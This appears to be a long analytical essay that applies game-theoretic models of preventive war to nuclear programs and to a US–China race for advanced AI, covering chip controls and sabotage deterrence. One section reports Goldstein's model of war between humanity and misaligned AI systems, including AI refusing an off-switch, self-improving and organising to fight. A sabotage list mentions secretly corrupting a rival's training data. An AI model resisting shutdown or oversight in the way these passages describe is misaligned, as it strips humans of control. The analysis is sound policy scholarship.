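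In the same article, Fuhrmann and Kreps judged an attack on Iran less likely than news coverage implied, partly because neither Israel nor the United States had a history of open war with it. They also thought a strike was unlikely to work, because Iran's facilities were spread out and some might be secret. Israel and the United States attacked Iran in June 2025. Israel and Iran had exchanged direct strikes in 2024, so the attack is consistent with the idea that earlier conflict makes an attack more likely. It also shows that a factor that makes an attack look unlikely can disappear within a year.

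### A preventive war game in the laboratory

Outside a laboratory, it is very hard to measure how much leaders care about the future. Tingley controlled this factor in *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011) by having 72 students play Fearon's game for money.

In each pair, one student played the rising state and offered the other a share of a prize worth 1. If the other student rejected the offer, both lost 0.2 and a lottery decided who would get the whole prize in that and every later period. The rising player had a 0.3 chance of winning the lottery in the first period and a 0.7 chance from then on. After each period, a computer decided at random whether the pair would continue. The chance of continuing, which represents δ, was 0.3 for half of the students and 0.7 for the other half.

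Fearon's condition gives a different prediction for each group. When δ = 0.3, the left side is 0.3 × 0.7 − 0.3 = −0.09, so there should be no war. The rising player should offer 0.73, and the declining player should accept. When δ = 0.7, the left side is 0.19 and the right side only 0.018. The declining player should then reject every offer, because even an offer of the whole prize would be worth 1.56 to that player over the game, compared with 2.13 from the lottery.

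Each student played every other student in the session once, then repeated the series. The table shows how often students rejected first-period offers in the second series, when they had more experience.

| First-period offers | Rejected when δ = 0.3 | Rejected when δ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| All offers | 51% | 63% |
| Offers of at least 0.5 | 45% | 61% |
| Offers of at least 0.7 | 35% | 61% |

Students rejected more offers when the game was likely to last longer. Across all offers, the evidence for this difference is weak (one-sided p = 0.08), and the difference did not appear in the first series. It is much clearer for generous offers, where it appeared in both series. The students' behaviour also moved towards the model's predictions with experience. When δ was 0.3, the average offer rose from 0.56 to 0.63, still short of the predicted 0.73.

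Tingley also ran the game with a game theory class. Students who played after a lecture on repeated games were 9 percentage points more likely to reject offers than those who played before it, but the 95 percent range ran from 5 points less likely to 25 points more likely.

The experiment supports the direction of the model's prediction better than its exact numbers. When δ was 0.7, students accepted 39 percent of the generous offers, though each acceptance lowered their expected winnings by at least 0.57. When δ was 0.3, they rejected many offers that they should have accepted according to the model, though some of those rejections were correct because an offer of exactly 0.7 is slightly too low.

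A longer game may also encourage people to gamble even if power is not shifting, because a single payment of 0.2 matters less compared with the total winnings. Every pair faced the same shift in power, so the experiment can't rule out this explanation. Repeating it with the rising player's chance held at 0.3 would test this, because Fearon's model then predicts no war at either value of δ.

### Why the United States did not attack China's program

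In the early 1960s, American leaders debating what to do about China weighed much the same factors that are in the models. Fuhrmann writes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that President Kennedy was deeply worried about a Chinese bomb and seriously considered using force. The options included attacking China's nuclear facilities with tactical nuclear weapons and sending Taiwanese saboteurs to destroy them.

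In July 1963, Kennedy instructed Averell Harriman, who was in Moscow to negotiate a ban on nuclear tests, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the Chinese program or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested.

Robert Johnson, an official in the State Department's Policy Planning Council, studied the prospect of a nuclear-armed China in 1963 and 1964. He concluded that a Chinese nuclear capability would not matter enough to justify actions that would do great political harm or carry high military risks. The United States could not be sure it had located all the important facilities. Even a successful attack would probably delay China's program by only a few years.

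On 15 September 1964, President Johnson's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, met with the secretaries of state and defense and the director of the CIA, and recorded their shared view. They would rather let China test a bomb than launch an unprovoked attack on its nuclear facilities, but if the United States found itself fighting China for other reasons, they would look closely at attacking the program. China tested its first bomb a month later.

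The decision fits Powell's game. If China's bomb would change little, p<sub>2</sub> was not much higher than p<sub>1</sub>. If an attack might lead to a wider war, f was high. If China could rebuild within a few years, an attack would have bought too little time, as in the earlier example of a war with a short-lived result. The officials' readiness to bomb the sites during another war also matches Fuhrmann and Kreps's finding that most attacks happened during wars.

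But all these reasons weighed against an attack, so the case does not show which was decisive. Officials who had already decided not to attack would also have had reason to list every argument for that decision.

### What the rarity of attacks does and does not show

The main objection to applying these models to nuclear programs is that preventive attacks are rare compared with the number of programs. *Almost nuclear*, a 2015 study, counts 31 countries that developed the capacity to build nuclear weapons between 1939 and 2012, which is one measure of how many opportunities for attack there were. Even after the strikes of 2025, only a few of these countries have suffered a peacetime attack on their nuclear facilities.

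That comparison overstates the problem, because many of the 31 were not trying to build a bomb or had no rival willing and able to attack them. The models do not predict attacks on programs that threaten nobody, so a better comparison would include only programs that alarmed a capable rival.

Governments have also planned attacks more often than they have carried them out. Fuhrmann describes Egyptian plans to destroy Israel's Dimona reactor in 1967 and a Soviet request in the 1970s for American help against a South African nuclear plant. In the 1980s Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, but India called it off at the last minute. The United States considered attacking North Korea's facilities in 1994, before the two countries reached an agreement. These cases show that the preventive motive is more common than preventive attacks,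 but often too weak to cause one.

Counts of bombed facilities also leave out other uses of force. According to Georgia Tech, at least four countries have captured, threatened, injured or killed scientists from nine national nuclear programs. States may use sabotage and threats of this kind instead of an attack, as they do in the models of hassling.

The rarity of preventive war is therefore not enough to refute the models, but it limits the values they can plausibly use. In Powell's game, the jump from 0.2 to 0.6 in the rising state's chance of winning causes a war if f, the fraction of the prize that fighting destroys, is 0.2 but not if it is 0.3. If researchers choose f after seeing whether there was a war, the model can fit almost any case. To test it, they need a separate measure of how much destruction leaders expected from a war and how far they expected a bomb to shift the balance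 of power.

### Deterrence and the cost of war

Under Debs and Monteiro's model, many expected attacks may not have happened because the threat of attack stopped governments from starting programs. This explanation is easy to fit into the models by raising s, the chance of detection. If the explanation is correct, private records should show governments giving up programs because they feared an attack, and attacks should mainly target programs that governments had hoped to hide.

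The evidence on hidden programs is mixed. Syria built its reactor in secret, but Osirak in Iraq and Bushehr in Iran were built openly as civilian projects, and Osirak was under international inspection. One answer is that Iraq still hid its intentions. Deterrence cannot explain the Chinese case, because China went ahead with a program that the United States was watching.

The models can also account for high costs of war, through f. Fuhrmann writes that these costs were part of why the United States did not attack China and North Korea. India also feared international condemnation if it bombed Kahuta. These accounts conflict with Fuhrmann and Kreps's statistical finding that retaliation and condemnation do not deter attacks.

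The two kinds of evidence may differ because costs matter most after leaders have begun to consider an attack. A study that groups attacks with abandoned plans to attack could miss this effect. A sharper test would compare attacks with abandoned plans, for programs that would change the balance of power by similar amounts. If costs explain the restraint, leaders should have expected higher costs when they abandoned a plan than when they attacked.

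### Does the bomb bring bargaining power?

States may also hold back because nuclear weapons shift the balance of power less than the models assume. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann argue in *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy* (2017) that nuclear weapons are good for deterring attacks but poor for forcing concessions from other states. A threat to use them to gain territory is hard to believe, because carrying it out would do so much harm to the state that made it. Matthew Kroenig, however, argues that nuclear weapons can be effective for coercion.

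For a single program, the models can represent this doubt with a smaller rise in p. But if the doubt were justified for nuclear weapons in general, these weapons would be a poor standard case of a large power shift. The models also use the same number, p, for both attack and defence, so they don't separate the two as Sechser and Fuhrmann do.

Suppose that, in Powell's game, a bomb lowers the value of war to the declining state from 0.64 to 0.32 per period but leaves its value to the rising state at 0.16. If the declining state makes the offers, it still needs to give up only 0.16 per period, so it has no reason to attack. If the rising state makes the demands, it can now take 0.68 per period. The declining state would then get at most 7.08 in total from peace, compared with 12.8 from fighting before the bomb exists, so it attacks. A purely defensive bomb can cause a preventive war, but only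 if it lets the rising state take something and leave its rival to decide whether to fight.

If nuclear weapons bring general bargaining power, a new nuclear state should win concessions in disputes where it previously could not. If they mainly deter, existing borders and settlements should become more secure but otherwise change little. Sobek and colleagues find that attacks become less frequent after a state gets the bomb, which is consistent with both views.

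A program may also give a state some influence before the bomb exists. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* describes three ways this can happen: a state can threaten to build weapons, threaten to retaliate later with weapons it does not yet have, or benefit from doubt about whether it already has them. The shift in power is then less sudden than the models usually assume. Suppose learning to enrich uranium raises the rising state's chance of winning from 0.2 to 0.35, and the weapon later raises it to 0.6. With f = 0.2 and the declining state making the offers, peace is possible if the weapon comes at least five periods after enrichment, but there would be a war if the whole increase came at once.

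### Leaders who see the same program differently

The explanations above change the numbers in the models, but differences between leaders challenge the assumption that a state acts as a single decision-maker who judges the odds accurately. Rachel Whitlark argues in *Nuclear Beliefs* (2017) that leaders' responses to nuclear programs depend on their existing beliefs about the spread of nuclear weapons and about whether a particular rival can be deterred. On her account, Kennedy was more alarmed by proliferation than Johnson and so considered force against China more seriously.

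The timing of the American debate over China's nuclear program fits Bas and Coe's model poorly. The model predicts that a state is most likely to attack when it thinks a weapons program is close to success. In 1963, Kennedy explored joint action with Moscow against China's program. By late August 1964, American intelligence had concluded from photographs that China's test site could be ready in about two months, yet Johnson's advisers preferred to let China test rather than attack.

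Besides the change of president, either of two developments between the decisions could have led a rational government to change its mind. Officials studied the likely effects of a Chinese bomb and judged them to be modest, and Khrushchev showed no interest in helping.

Bélanger describes another source of disagreement within a single administration. Officials who oppose a strike cite the other state's past restraint as evidence that it can be deterred once it has the bomb, and an attack becomes less likely if they persuade their colleagues. In Fearon's model this argument should not work, because even a restrained government will demand more once it is stronger. A model in which the declining state is unsure of its rival's aims could account for the argument's influence.

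Modellers could give each leader a different estimate of p<sub>2</sub> or f, but the models do not explain where such estimates come from. To use them for prediction, researchers would have to measure each leader's beliefs before the crisis. The most useful cases would be those in which a new leader takes office while the program, the intelligence about it and the likely losses from an attack stay the same. Whitlark's explanation is better if policy changes with the leader, but the bargaining models are right to leave beliefs out if leaders with different beliefs make the same choice.

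## Whether advanced AI would shift power in the way the models require

Researchers can check the models of preventive war against decades of nuclear programs, but advanced AI has no such record. The next best test is whether advanced AI would meet the models' conditions: a large, fast and lasting shift in power, an attack that could stop that shift, and a war with losses small enough to make it worth fighting.

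Several American companies say they want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed people across a wide range of tasks. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, see some chance that the United States will have AGI well before any other country. The United States would then be the rising state and China would most likely be the declining state, though the models work the same way with the roles reversed.

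### Burdette and Demelash's framework

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) lists variables that make preventive war more or less likely and applies them to AGI. The research organisation RAND published a later version as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, quotes the list in his newsletter *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025). The four variables he gives correspond roughly to the inputs of the bargaining models.

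| Burdette and Demelash's variable | Counterpart in the bargaining models |
|---|---|
| Character of the expected shift in power | How far, how fast and for how long the rising state's chance of winning increases |
| Effectiveness of preventive strategies | How much of the increase an attack would prevent, and for how long |
| Cost of preventive strategies | f, the fraction of the benefits that war destroys |
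| Whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable | No counterpart in Fearon's or Powell's model |

The last variable covers fear that a stronger rival will make excessive demands, as well as fear of armed conflict. In Fearon's model, the rising state always demands more, whoever governs it. Burdette and Demelash let leaders' judgement of the rival vary, which brings their framework closer to models in which a declining state is unsure of its rival's aims.

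An analysis of three scenarios concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. The danger is higher if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, and highest if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first state's lead to last. Slow diffusion of AI into the economy and the armed forces lowers the risk, because a state that is behind may think it has time to catch up.

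Burdette and Demelash also found that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. In Powell's game, the size of the shift does not explain this difference. Suppose one state has AGI, and getting it too will raise its rival's chance of winning from 0.1 to 0.5. With δ = 0.95, the first state attacks if f/(1 − f) is less than 0.95 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.375, which means that war would destroy less than about 27 percent of the benefits. If neither state has AGI and getting it will raise the rival's chance from 0.5 to 0.9, the value is 0.355 and the limit is about 26 percent.

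The difference more likely lies in the expected cost of war. A state that already has AGI may expect to win at little cost, while a state trying to prevent a monopoly must attack an equal. The state with AGI also has less need to guess how much military power the technology brings. But if its rival has nuclear weapons, a monopoly on AGI makes the cost of war low only if AGI can also prevent nuclear retaliation.

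### How large the shift could be

Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, that whoever leads on superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, will have a decisive military advantage. A state would have a decisive strategic advantage if that lead let it impose its preferred outcomes on all others and keep doing so. Patell and Guest list the usual routes to a decisive strategic advantage: new kinds of weapon, devastating cyberattacks and highly effective influence operations abroad. They call these capabilities speculative. The state would also have to reduce the damage it expected from retaliation to a level it could accept, which requires many difficult technical conditions to hold at once.

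Powell's game needs a small change to represent this, because an AI strong enough to disarm an opponent would make a later war less destructive than a war today. Let f<sub>1</sub> be the fraction that war destroys before the shift and f<sub>2</sub> the fraction it destroys afterwards. By the same steps as before, the declining state attacks if

(1 − p<sub>1</sub>)(1 − f<sub>1</sub>) > 1 − δp<sub>2</sub>(1 − f<sub>2</sub>).

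If the rising state gains a complete strategic advantage, p<sub>2</sub> is 1 and f<sub>2</sub> is 0. The declining state then gets one period's benefits from peace and nothing afterwards. If p<sub>1</sub> = 0.2, it does better to fight now unless war would destroy more than about 94 percent of what is in dispute. A government certain that its rival would gain such an advantage could rationally accept an extremely destructive war.

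The result reverses if nuclear retaliation still works after the shift. Suppose war destroys 90 percent of the benefits both before and after the shift. Peace is then worth 18.1 to the declining state and war today only 1.6, even if the rising state is sure to win a later war. If war always destroys at least half of the benefits and the declining state makes the offers, no shift in power is large enough to cause a preventive war. How much AI would improve an army therefore matters less than whether AI would end the threat of nuclear retaliation.

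### Whether AI could overcome nuclear deterrence

In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Fearon says he thinks AGI is unlikely to undo the effects of nuclear weapons. He argues that these weapons are different because a state can use them against an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea's economy is tiny beside those of the United States, China or South Korea, but its nuclear forces make it fairly safe from invasion by any of them. Faster economic growth from AGI would not change this.

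A state would need either a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence to escape retaliation. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons at about the same time. Thousands of pieces of equipment would have to work as intended in an operation that nobody could fully rehearse. Better analysis of sensor data would help, but the target could add decoys. Fearon doubts that even a superintelligent system could reliably estimate the chance of success. Cyberattacks on the target's communications might disable its forces, but probably only temporarily, and the target could isolate those systems more strictly from outside networks.

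Defence faces similar difficulties. A state worried about missile defences can build missiles that change course unpredictably. Instead of using missiles, it could also hide small bombs in the attacker's country or release underwater drones near its ports. Russia has already responded to American missile defences by developing a long-range nuclear torpedo. Fearon can imagine AI overcoming all of these measures only if it could control the minds of particular people, an ability that might raise more urgent problems than nuclear strategy.

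Fearon's argument works better against the claim that a leader could launch a first strike with confidence than as a reason for the target to feel safe. A declining state can reasonably worry about whether its deterrent will still work in a few years, even if the rising state is not certain that a strike would succeed. Fearon accepts that partial progress towards a first-strike capability would set off costly and dangerous arms racing and make both sides more afraid in a crisis. He also assumes that the target adapts in time, which depends on how fast AI improves.

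AI could still change the outcome of smaller wars. Fearon compares it to drones, which helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and mentions better targeting of American forces in a Chinese attack on Taiwan. In Powell's game, if a limited war would destroy only 10 percent of what is in dispute, an increase in the rising state's chance of winning from 0.2 to about 0.33 is enough to cause that war. If there is also a one-in-ten risk that the war escalates and destroys everything, the chance would have to rise to about 0.46. The models therefore give more reason to worry about regional disputes than about world domination, as long as both sides think they can keep the war limited.

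### How quickly a lead between companies would reach an army

Most of what is known about leads in AI concerns companies and their products, whereas p is a state's chance of winning a war. For a company's lead to raise p, a government has to obtain the technology, and its armed forces have to build weapons around it and learn to use them. Fearon gives the example of an AI with a brilliant design for drone swarms. People must still build the factories and make thousands of small decisions about production, then thousands more about how the armed forces will use the drones. These people disagree and have different information, and Fearon does not expect better AI to remove those constraints.

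However, companies and the state are not fully separate. Patell and Guest note that the American government has made awards of up to $200 million for military AI to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and that it could draw closer to such companies in future. Rivals may also see a connection where there is little. When DeepMind, a British-based company owned by Google's parent, built a program that played the board game Go better than any human, Chinese military researchers treated the program's abilities as an extension of American state power. A company's lead can therefore alarm a foreign government before any army has benefited from it.

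In the models, a slower conversion lowers the risk only if it is much slower. If a period is a year, a shift from 0.2 to 0.6 causes a war when f = 0.2 unless it takes about six years. Twelve small monthly increases within one year would look gradual at the time, but the declining state would lose almost as much as from a single jump. Whether AI could progress that fast is conjecture. Clark cites recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones, as the kind of development that would change the military balance very quickly and make an attack more likely.

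### What a temporary lead does

A rival may expect to catch up in AI or to gain strength in another field. According to Patell and Guest, compounding effects may turn a small initial lead into a much larger one. Both are forecasts, and neither includes an estimate of how long a military advantage would last.

A short lead can be as dangerous as a long one. In the earlier example, the advantage lasted only one period, but the states still fought because war settled the dispute for good.

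The result changes if the leader's gains end with its lead. Suppose the leader's chance of winning rises from 0.2 to 0.6 for a limited time, during which it can demand 0.48 per period. After that it can again demand only 0.16. The declining state could still settle the dispute for good by attacking before the rise, which is worth 12.8 to it with f = 0.2. The table shows what it gets by waiting.

| Length of the lead | Value of waiting to the declining state | What it does |
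|---|---|---|
| 2 periods | 16.4 | Waits |
| 10 periods | 14.5 | Waits |
| 20 periods | 13.1 | Waits |
| 30 periods | 12.2 | Attacks |
| Permanent | 10.9 | Attacks |

The lead has to last more than 22 periods to cause a war. If the leader could make its gains permanent by force, a lead of one period would be enough. Figures on how quickly companies overtake each other are therefore not enough to judge whether an AI lead could cause a war. That also depends on how much a state could do while its lead lasts, for instance whether it could disarm its rival or destroy the rival's AI program. If Fearon is right about nuclear weapons, a leader would find it hard to disarm a nuclear rival in a few months or years.

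### Whether rivals could see it coming

The AI policy research institute IAPS expects China to follow American AI progress closely. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an IAPS paper, says that China has advanced espionage capabilities and that American AI projects are unlikely to have good enough security to keep their technical work secret. If so, China is less likely to be surprised by an American lead, but it would also have more time to consider an attack as it watched that lead grow.

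A state may be able to tell that a rival's AI is advancing without knowing what the rival will use it for. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in their chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that civilian and military AI often do the same things and depend on each other, unlike nuclear technology, which has visible plants and few uses. To check an agreement, inspectors would have to look deep into a state's military and economic secrets. This is a severe form of the problem Vaynman and Coe found in arms control generally. Miles Brundage, another contributor, thinks outside signs alone are unlikely to show whether a data centre is doing military work, but he is more hopeful about a combination of special hardware and software checks. Chips can do only a finite number of calculations, so inspectors could in principle ask a state to account for most of its computing power.

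Civilian uses also weaken the models' result that certain detection deters arming. In the example based on Debs and Monteiro's model, the rising state gets 2.2 from arming when detection is certain and 3.2 from holding back. If an AI program also earns 2 from commercial customers before the attack comes, arming is worth 4.2, and the threat of attack does not deter the rising state even when detection is certain. The declining state would have to offer something in return for restraint in addition to threatening attack.

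Sarah Kreps sees the long period of ambiguity before AGI as the main danger, because governments may misjudge each other's abilities and intentions. She suggests that a faster and more transparent race could be more stable. Brundage thinks speed is dangerous because it leads companies and states to cut corners on safety and security. The models give Kreps some support on transparency but little on speed. In the earlier example of a program that succeeds by chance, the declining state waits if the chance of success in each period is 10 percent but attacks if it is 25 percent. A shorter period of uncertainty would help only if governments also became less afraid of the outcome.

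### Whether an attack would work

If progress towards AGI depends on very large data centres, an attacker has obvious targets. Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, during its conflict with the United States, so such buildings are clearly vulnerable. It is much less certain how long their loss would delay a major AI program, because the researchers would keep their knowledge and copies of trained models might survive elsewhere. In Powell's game, a full war was worth fighting for a temporary result only if the result lasted at least five periods, even when the damage ended sooner. An attack that deprived a large economy of computing power for a year or two would fall well short of that.

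A limited attack needs less justification, and a state might hope to avoid blame. In another chapter of the same collection, Karl Mueller points out that an attacker could keep a cyberattack, sabotage or an assassination covert, and a threat to retaliate deters less if the victim cannot tell who attacked. Covert measures may therefore tempt states more than war does.

Clark reports that the RAND researchers recommend spreading data centres out, hardening them and building spare capacity, so that development does not depend on a few vulnerable sites. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour resilience over trying to win the race or slow it down. Resilience makes an attack less tempting by reducing what it would achieve.

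But the timing of such measures matters, as it did for underground enrichment plants. In the earlier example, the declining state attacked if a weapon was due within five periods of when the program became invulnerable. If a rival expects a decisive AI soon and can see that its targets will shortly be out of reach, hardening them may lead it to attack sooner. Building resilience is safer while AGI still seems far off.

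### Why leaders' beliefs weigh so much

Nearly every input discussed so far depends on a forecast. A government deciding whether to bomb a reactor knows roughly what a nuclear weapon can do, but no government has seen the military effect of AGI, so estimates of p<sub>2</sub> rest on beliefs about the technology. Mueller observes that a government could attack because it fears a rival will soon be capable of a disarming strike, even if such a strike is technically impossible.

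The model shows how strong those beliefs would have to be. Suppose the declining state believes that, with probability b, AI will let its rival take everything from the next period on, at no cost, and that otherwise nothing will change. As before, p<sub>1</sub> = 0.2 and δ = 0.95.

1. War now is worth 16(1 − f) to the declining state.
2. If it waits, it keeps this period's benefits, worth 1.
3. From the next period on, it gets nothing if AI proves decisive. If AI does not, peace is worth 20 − 4(1 − f).
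4. It therefore attacks if 16(1 − f) > 1 + 0.95(1 − b)[20 − 4(1 − f)].

This assumes the question will eventually be settled for good. A leader may instead believe that a breakthrough could come in any period, so that even a small chance in each period accumulates over time. The table gives the lowest belief that leads to an attack in each case.

| Share of benefits that war destroys | Chance that AI proves decisive, if settled next period | Chance of a decisive breakthrough in each period, if the risk recurs |
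|---|---|---|
| 20% | 26% | 3% |
| 50% | 59% | 8% |
| 90% | 97% | 61% |

A fairly small fear that AI will be decisive is enough for leaders to attack if they think they can keep the war limited, but they need to be nearly convinced of it if they expect a nuclear war. Burdette and Demelash's judgement that war is unlikely fits the bottom row, and their concern about leaders' beliefs fits the top row. An attack requires leaders to believe both that AI will leave them at their enemy's mercy and that they can stop it without the general war they fear.

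Clark concludes that people who advise governments may make an attack more likely if they persuade leaders that AI will transform the balance of power, but will leave leaders less prepared if they say little. He sums up by saying that the future of conflict over AI probably depends on whether leaders are convinced of AI's importance. This goes too far, since a leader can be convinced and still judge that an attack would fail or not be worth the consequences.

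IAPS thinks that influential people in China are more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's language models can scale up to superintelligence. Such doubts lower the risk of a Chinese attack while they last. But a dramatic success could quickly end them, leaving China with less time to adapt and more reason to hurry.

### Why a promise of restraint is hard to believe

A state on the way to AGI would face an extreme form of the commitment problem Fearon described. It could promise to leave its rivals alone, and they might then welcome its progress, since they could share in new medicines and other benefits. But while a rising state with ordinary power still has to care about trade, allies and its reputation, one with a decisive strategic advantage might not, because nobody could punish it for breaking its word. The commitment problem therefore makes war more likely even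 if the rising state intends to keep its promise.

Patell and Guest adapt one of Fearon's later models to this problem. The state that stands to gain the advantage is either restrained or aggressive, and only it knows which. It can send a costly signal of restraint. Its rival then decides whether to start a war, which costs both sides c. If the rival does not attack, the first state gains the advantage and decides whether to use it to destroy the rival's sovereignty.

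Suppose a rival would lose 20 by going to war and 100 by losing its sovereignty. It attacks if it thinks the chance of being conquered is above 20 percent. The other state can't reassure it by spending money in advance. An aggressive state would spend at least as much as a restrained one to avoid being attacked, because it also expects to gain from conquest. A penalty imposed only if the state breaks a promise not to conquer the rival works better, but it must be larger than what the state could gain by conquest.

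A state could back a promise of restraint by handing assets to a third party, which would return them only if the state kept its word. But if AI made the state far richer, sums that look enormous today might become trivial to it, and a sufficiently powerful state might seize the assets back. Building AI that refuses to help with conquest would remove the temptation, but developers cannot yet make systems refuse reliably, and rivals would need proof that the state had no secret system without the restriction. Even sincere leaders cannot guarantee what their successors will do, or be sure how they themselves would behave with so much power.

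All this assumes that the rival expects the worst, but it may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the other state will get one, or that the state would use it for conquest. If the rival gives each of these a 50 percent chance and they are independent, its chance of being conquered is 12.5 percent, below the 20 percent that would justify an attack in the example. A modest promise of restraint may then be enough to prevent an attack, and it may have to hold only until the rival catches up. Patell and Guest are right that this makes restraint more practical than in the extreme case. But the three are probably not independent, because a breakthrough that convinced the rival that a decisive advantage is possible could also make the other two seem more likely.

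### The same model for conflict between humans and AI systems

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein replaces the declining state with humanity and the rising state with AI systems. He considers systems that pursue goals in conflict with ours, reason strategically and have roughly human-level power. Much weaker systems would pose little threat, and much stronger ones would not need to bargain.

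He expects power to shift towards such systems because more data and computing power make AI more capable, some abilities appear abruptly as systems grow, and AI may help improve itself. Sudden jumps are the most dangerous, as in the models of war between states. The two sides could also easily disagree about who would win, since nobody has fought such a war and tests of AI ability do not translate into odds of victory.

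Some of the likely bargains would shift power. AI systems would be weaker in every later dispute if they accepted an off-switch, as would humans if they allowed AI systems to improve themselves. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, because even a limited right to improve would shift power somewhat. But Fearon found that states can usually avoid war over strategic territory if each transfer changes the odds of winning a war only a little, so a series of small concessions might work for self-improvement too. An off-switch is harder to divide, so it is more like a mountain pass, whose transfer changes the odds abruptly.

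Unlike states, AI systems might not have a government that can negotiate and keep a bargain. Goldstein replies that they could organise themselves, or could fight something closer to a civil war without a government. He also holds that no human conflict has involved a party whose abilities could suddenly and unpredictably increase by a vast amount. The first nuclear weapons are close to a counterexample, and the United States did not attack the Soviet Union to stop it from getting them.

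## Delaying a rival's AI through controls, sabotage or agreed pauses

States can try to delay advanced AI by keeping chips from a rival, sabotaging its projects or agreeing with it to slow down. In the models, these measures prevent a war if they make the shift in power small enough, but postpone it if they only delay the shift.

With AI, the size of the shift in power depends on the gap between the two states' AI. IAPS points out that reaching superintelligence a week before a rival does not automatically allow a state to dominate it. If Chinese AI stays nearly as good as American AI, China is unlikely to lose its place as a great power. A delay that affects both states equally may therefore leave the danger unchanged, while one that affects only the state that is behind may increase it.

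### Chip export controls

The United States restricts China's access to advanced chips, which developers need in large numbers to train and run AI systems. In late November 2026, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that Washington was licensing the sale of some, such as Nvidia's H200 processors.

The case for controls is that computing power largely determines how capable an AI system is. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) cites a correlation of more than 95 percent between the computing power behind AI models and their scores on standard tests. A state short of chips will therefore probably have weaker AI, but the correlation does not show how far it could compensate with better methods. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr expects computing power to come as much from linking chips together as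 from the power of each chip, which would also weaken the controls.

Smuggling is another weakness. A company in Singapore could buy chips legally and then send them to China. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a licence that identifies each high-end chip and its owner, more inspectors, and firmware that shuts a chip down if it detects that it is in the wrong country. These measures are meant mainly to keep chips from terrorists and small hostile states. China is a harder case because a large economy can try to build its own chip industry.

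The effect of the controls is hard to measure because nobody can observe how China would have done without them. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says the United States still has an advantage but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. NIPP, an American defence policy institute, argues that China knows it is behind, especially in AI models and the hardware to run advanced ones. Controls would widen a hardware gap, but the gap in models may have other causes.

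Whether controls make war less likely depends on which state would otherwise gain power. Suppose China is catching up in Powell's game, with δ = 0.95 and f = 0.2. Its chance of winning a limited war is 0.3 and would rise to 0.6 with unrestricted chips. The United States would attack, because a single jump from 0.3 to anything above about 0.58 leads to war. If controls hold China to 0.5, there is no war.

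Now suppose the two states are evenly matched militarily, but the United States is pulling ahead in AI. If China can buy chips, AI will raise the American chance of winning a war from 0.5 to 0.7. China tolerates a rise to about 0.79, so it does not attack. If chip controls leave China further behind and the American chance rises to 0.85, China does better to attack first. Controls can therefore reassure American leaders while giving Chinese leaders a reason to attack early.

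The second case does not seem to describe Chinese opinion so far. According to Mazarr, Chinese experts by most reports do not see a moment of decisive disadvantage approaching. They expect a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model.

Chip controls shrink China's eventual gain only if they last and China finds no substitute. If China is likely to produce comparable chips by a date that both states can foresee, controls mostly postpone the gain. If China's own production improves gradually, controls spread the gain over more years, which helps prevent war only if the gain comes slowly enough.

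Like land in Chadefaux's model, chips are both valuable in themselves and a source of power, so licensed sales are a concession that changes the balance between the two states. Small sales should be safe for the same reason as small transfers of territory. But they may also make the buyer dependent on the seller, and, as in the earlier embargo example, threatening to cut off supplies that a state's existing strength depends on can provoke a war. By that reasoning, steady controls are safer than generous sales followed by a sudden ban.

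### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rivals can already restrain each other by threatening sabotage. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate in which neither side can attack without being destroyed. A state that seeks a monopoly on superintelligence must expect a rival to disable its project, so it should not try. They think this situation exists by default, and that governments need to recognise it but don't need a treaty.

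Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) responded for RAND in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. In a later essay, Mazarr restates their main objections, which challenge nearly every premise of the argument.

The argument depends on rivals being able to detect a dangerous project. Hendrycks and colleagues think spying is easy, since a single unknown flaw in a phone or an office chat program could expose most AI companies, and satellites would reveal a huge government research site in the desert. The RAND researchers doubt that such intelligence would be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious moment to attack. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, and sooner in some fields than in others.

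Hendrycks and colleagues name one danger sign, an "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. They calculate that even a tenfold speedup would fit ten years of progress into one. This threshold is clearer than superintelligence itself, but the automation of research can also increase gradually, and a rival would have to know how much of the work people still did.

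Rivals must also be able to disable the project by limited means. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of measures:

- spying on developers;
- secretly corrupting training data or the finished model;
- openly hacking a data centre's cooling system or power supply;
- bombing the data centre or its power plant;
- threatening targets that have nothing to do with AI.

The RAND researchers object that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues had already written that bombing would probably be unnecessary. That is a fair answer if the aim is to ruin one training run, which requires much less than destroying an industry. But the developers would still have their chips and staff and could start again, so the measures least likely to cause a war may also gain the least time.

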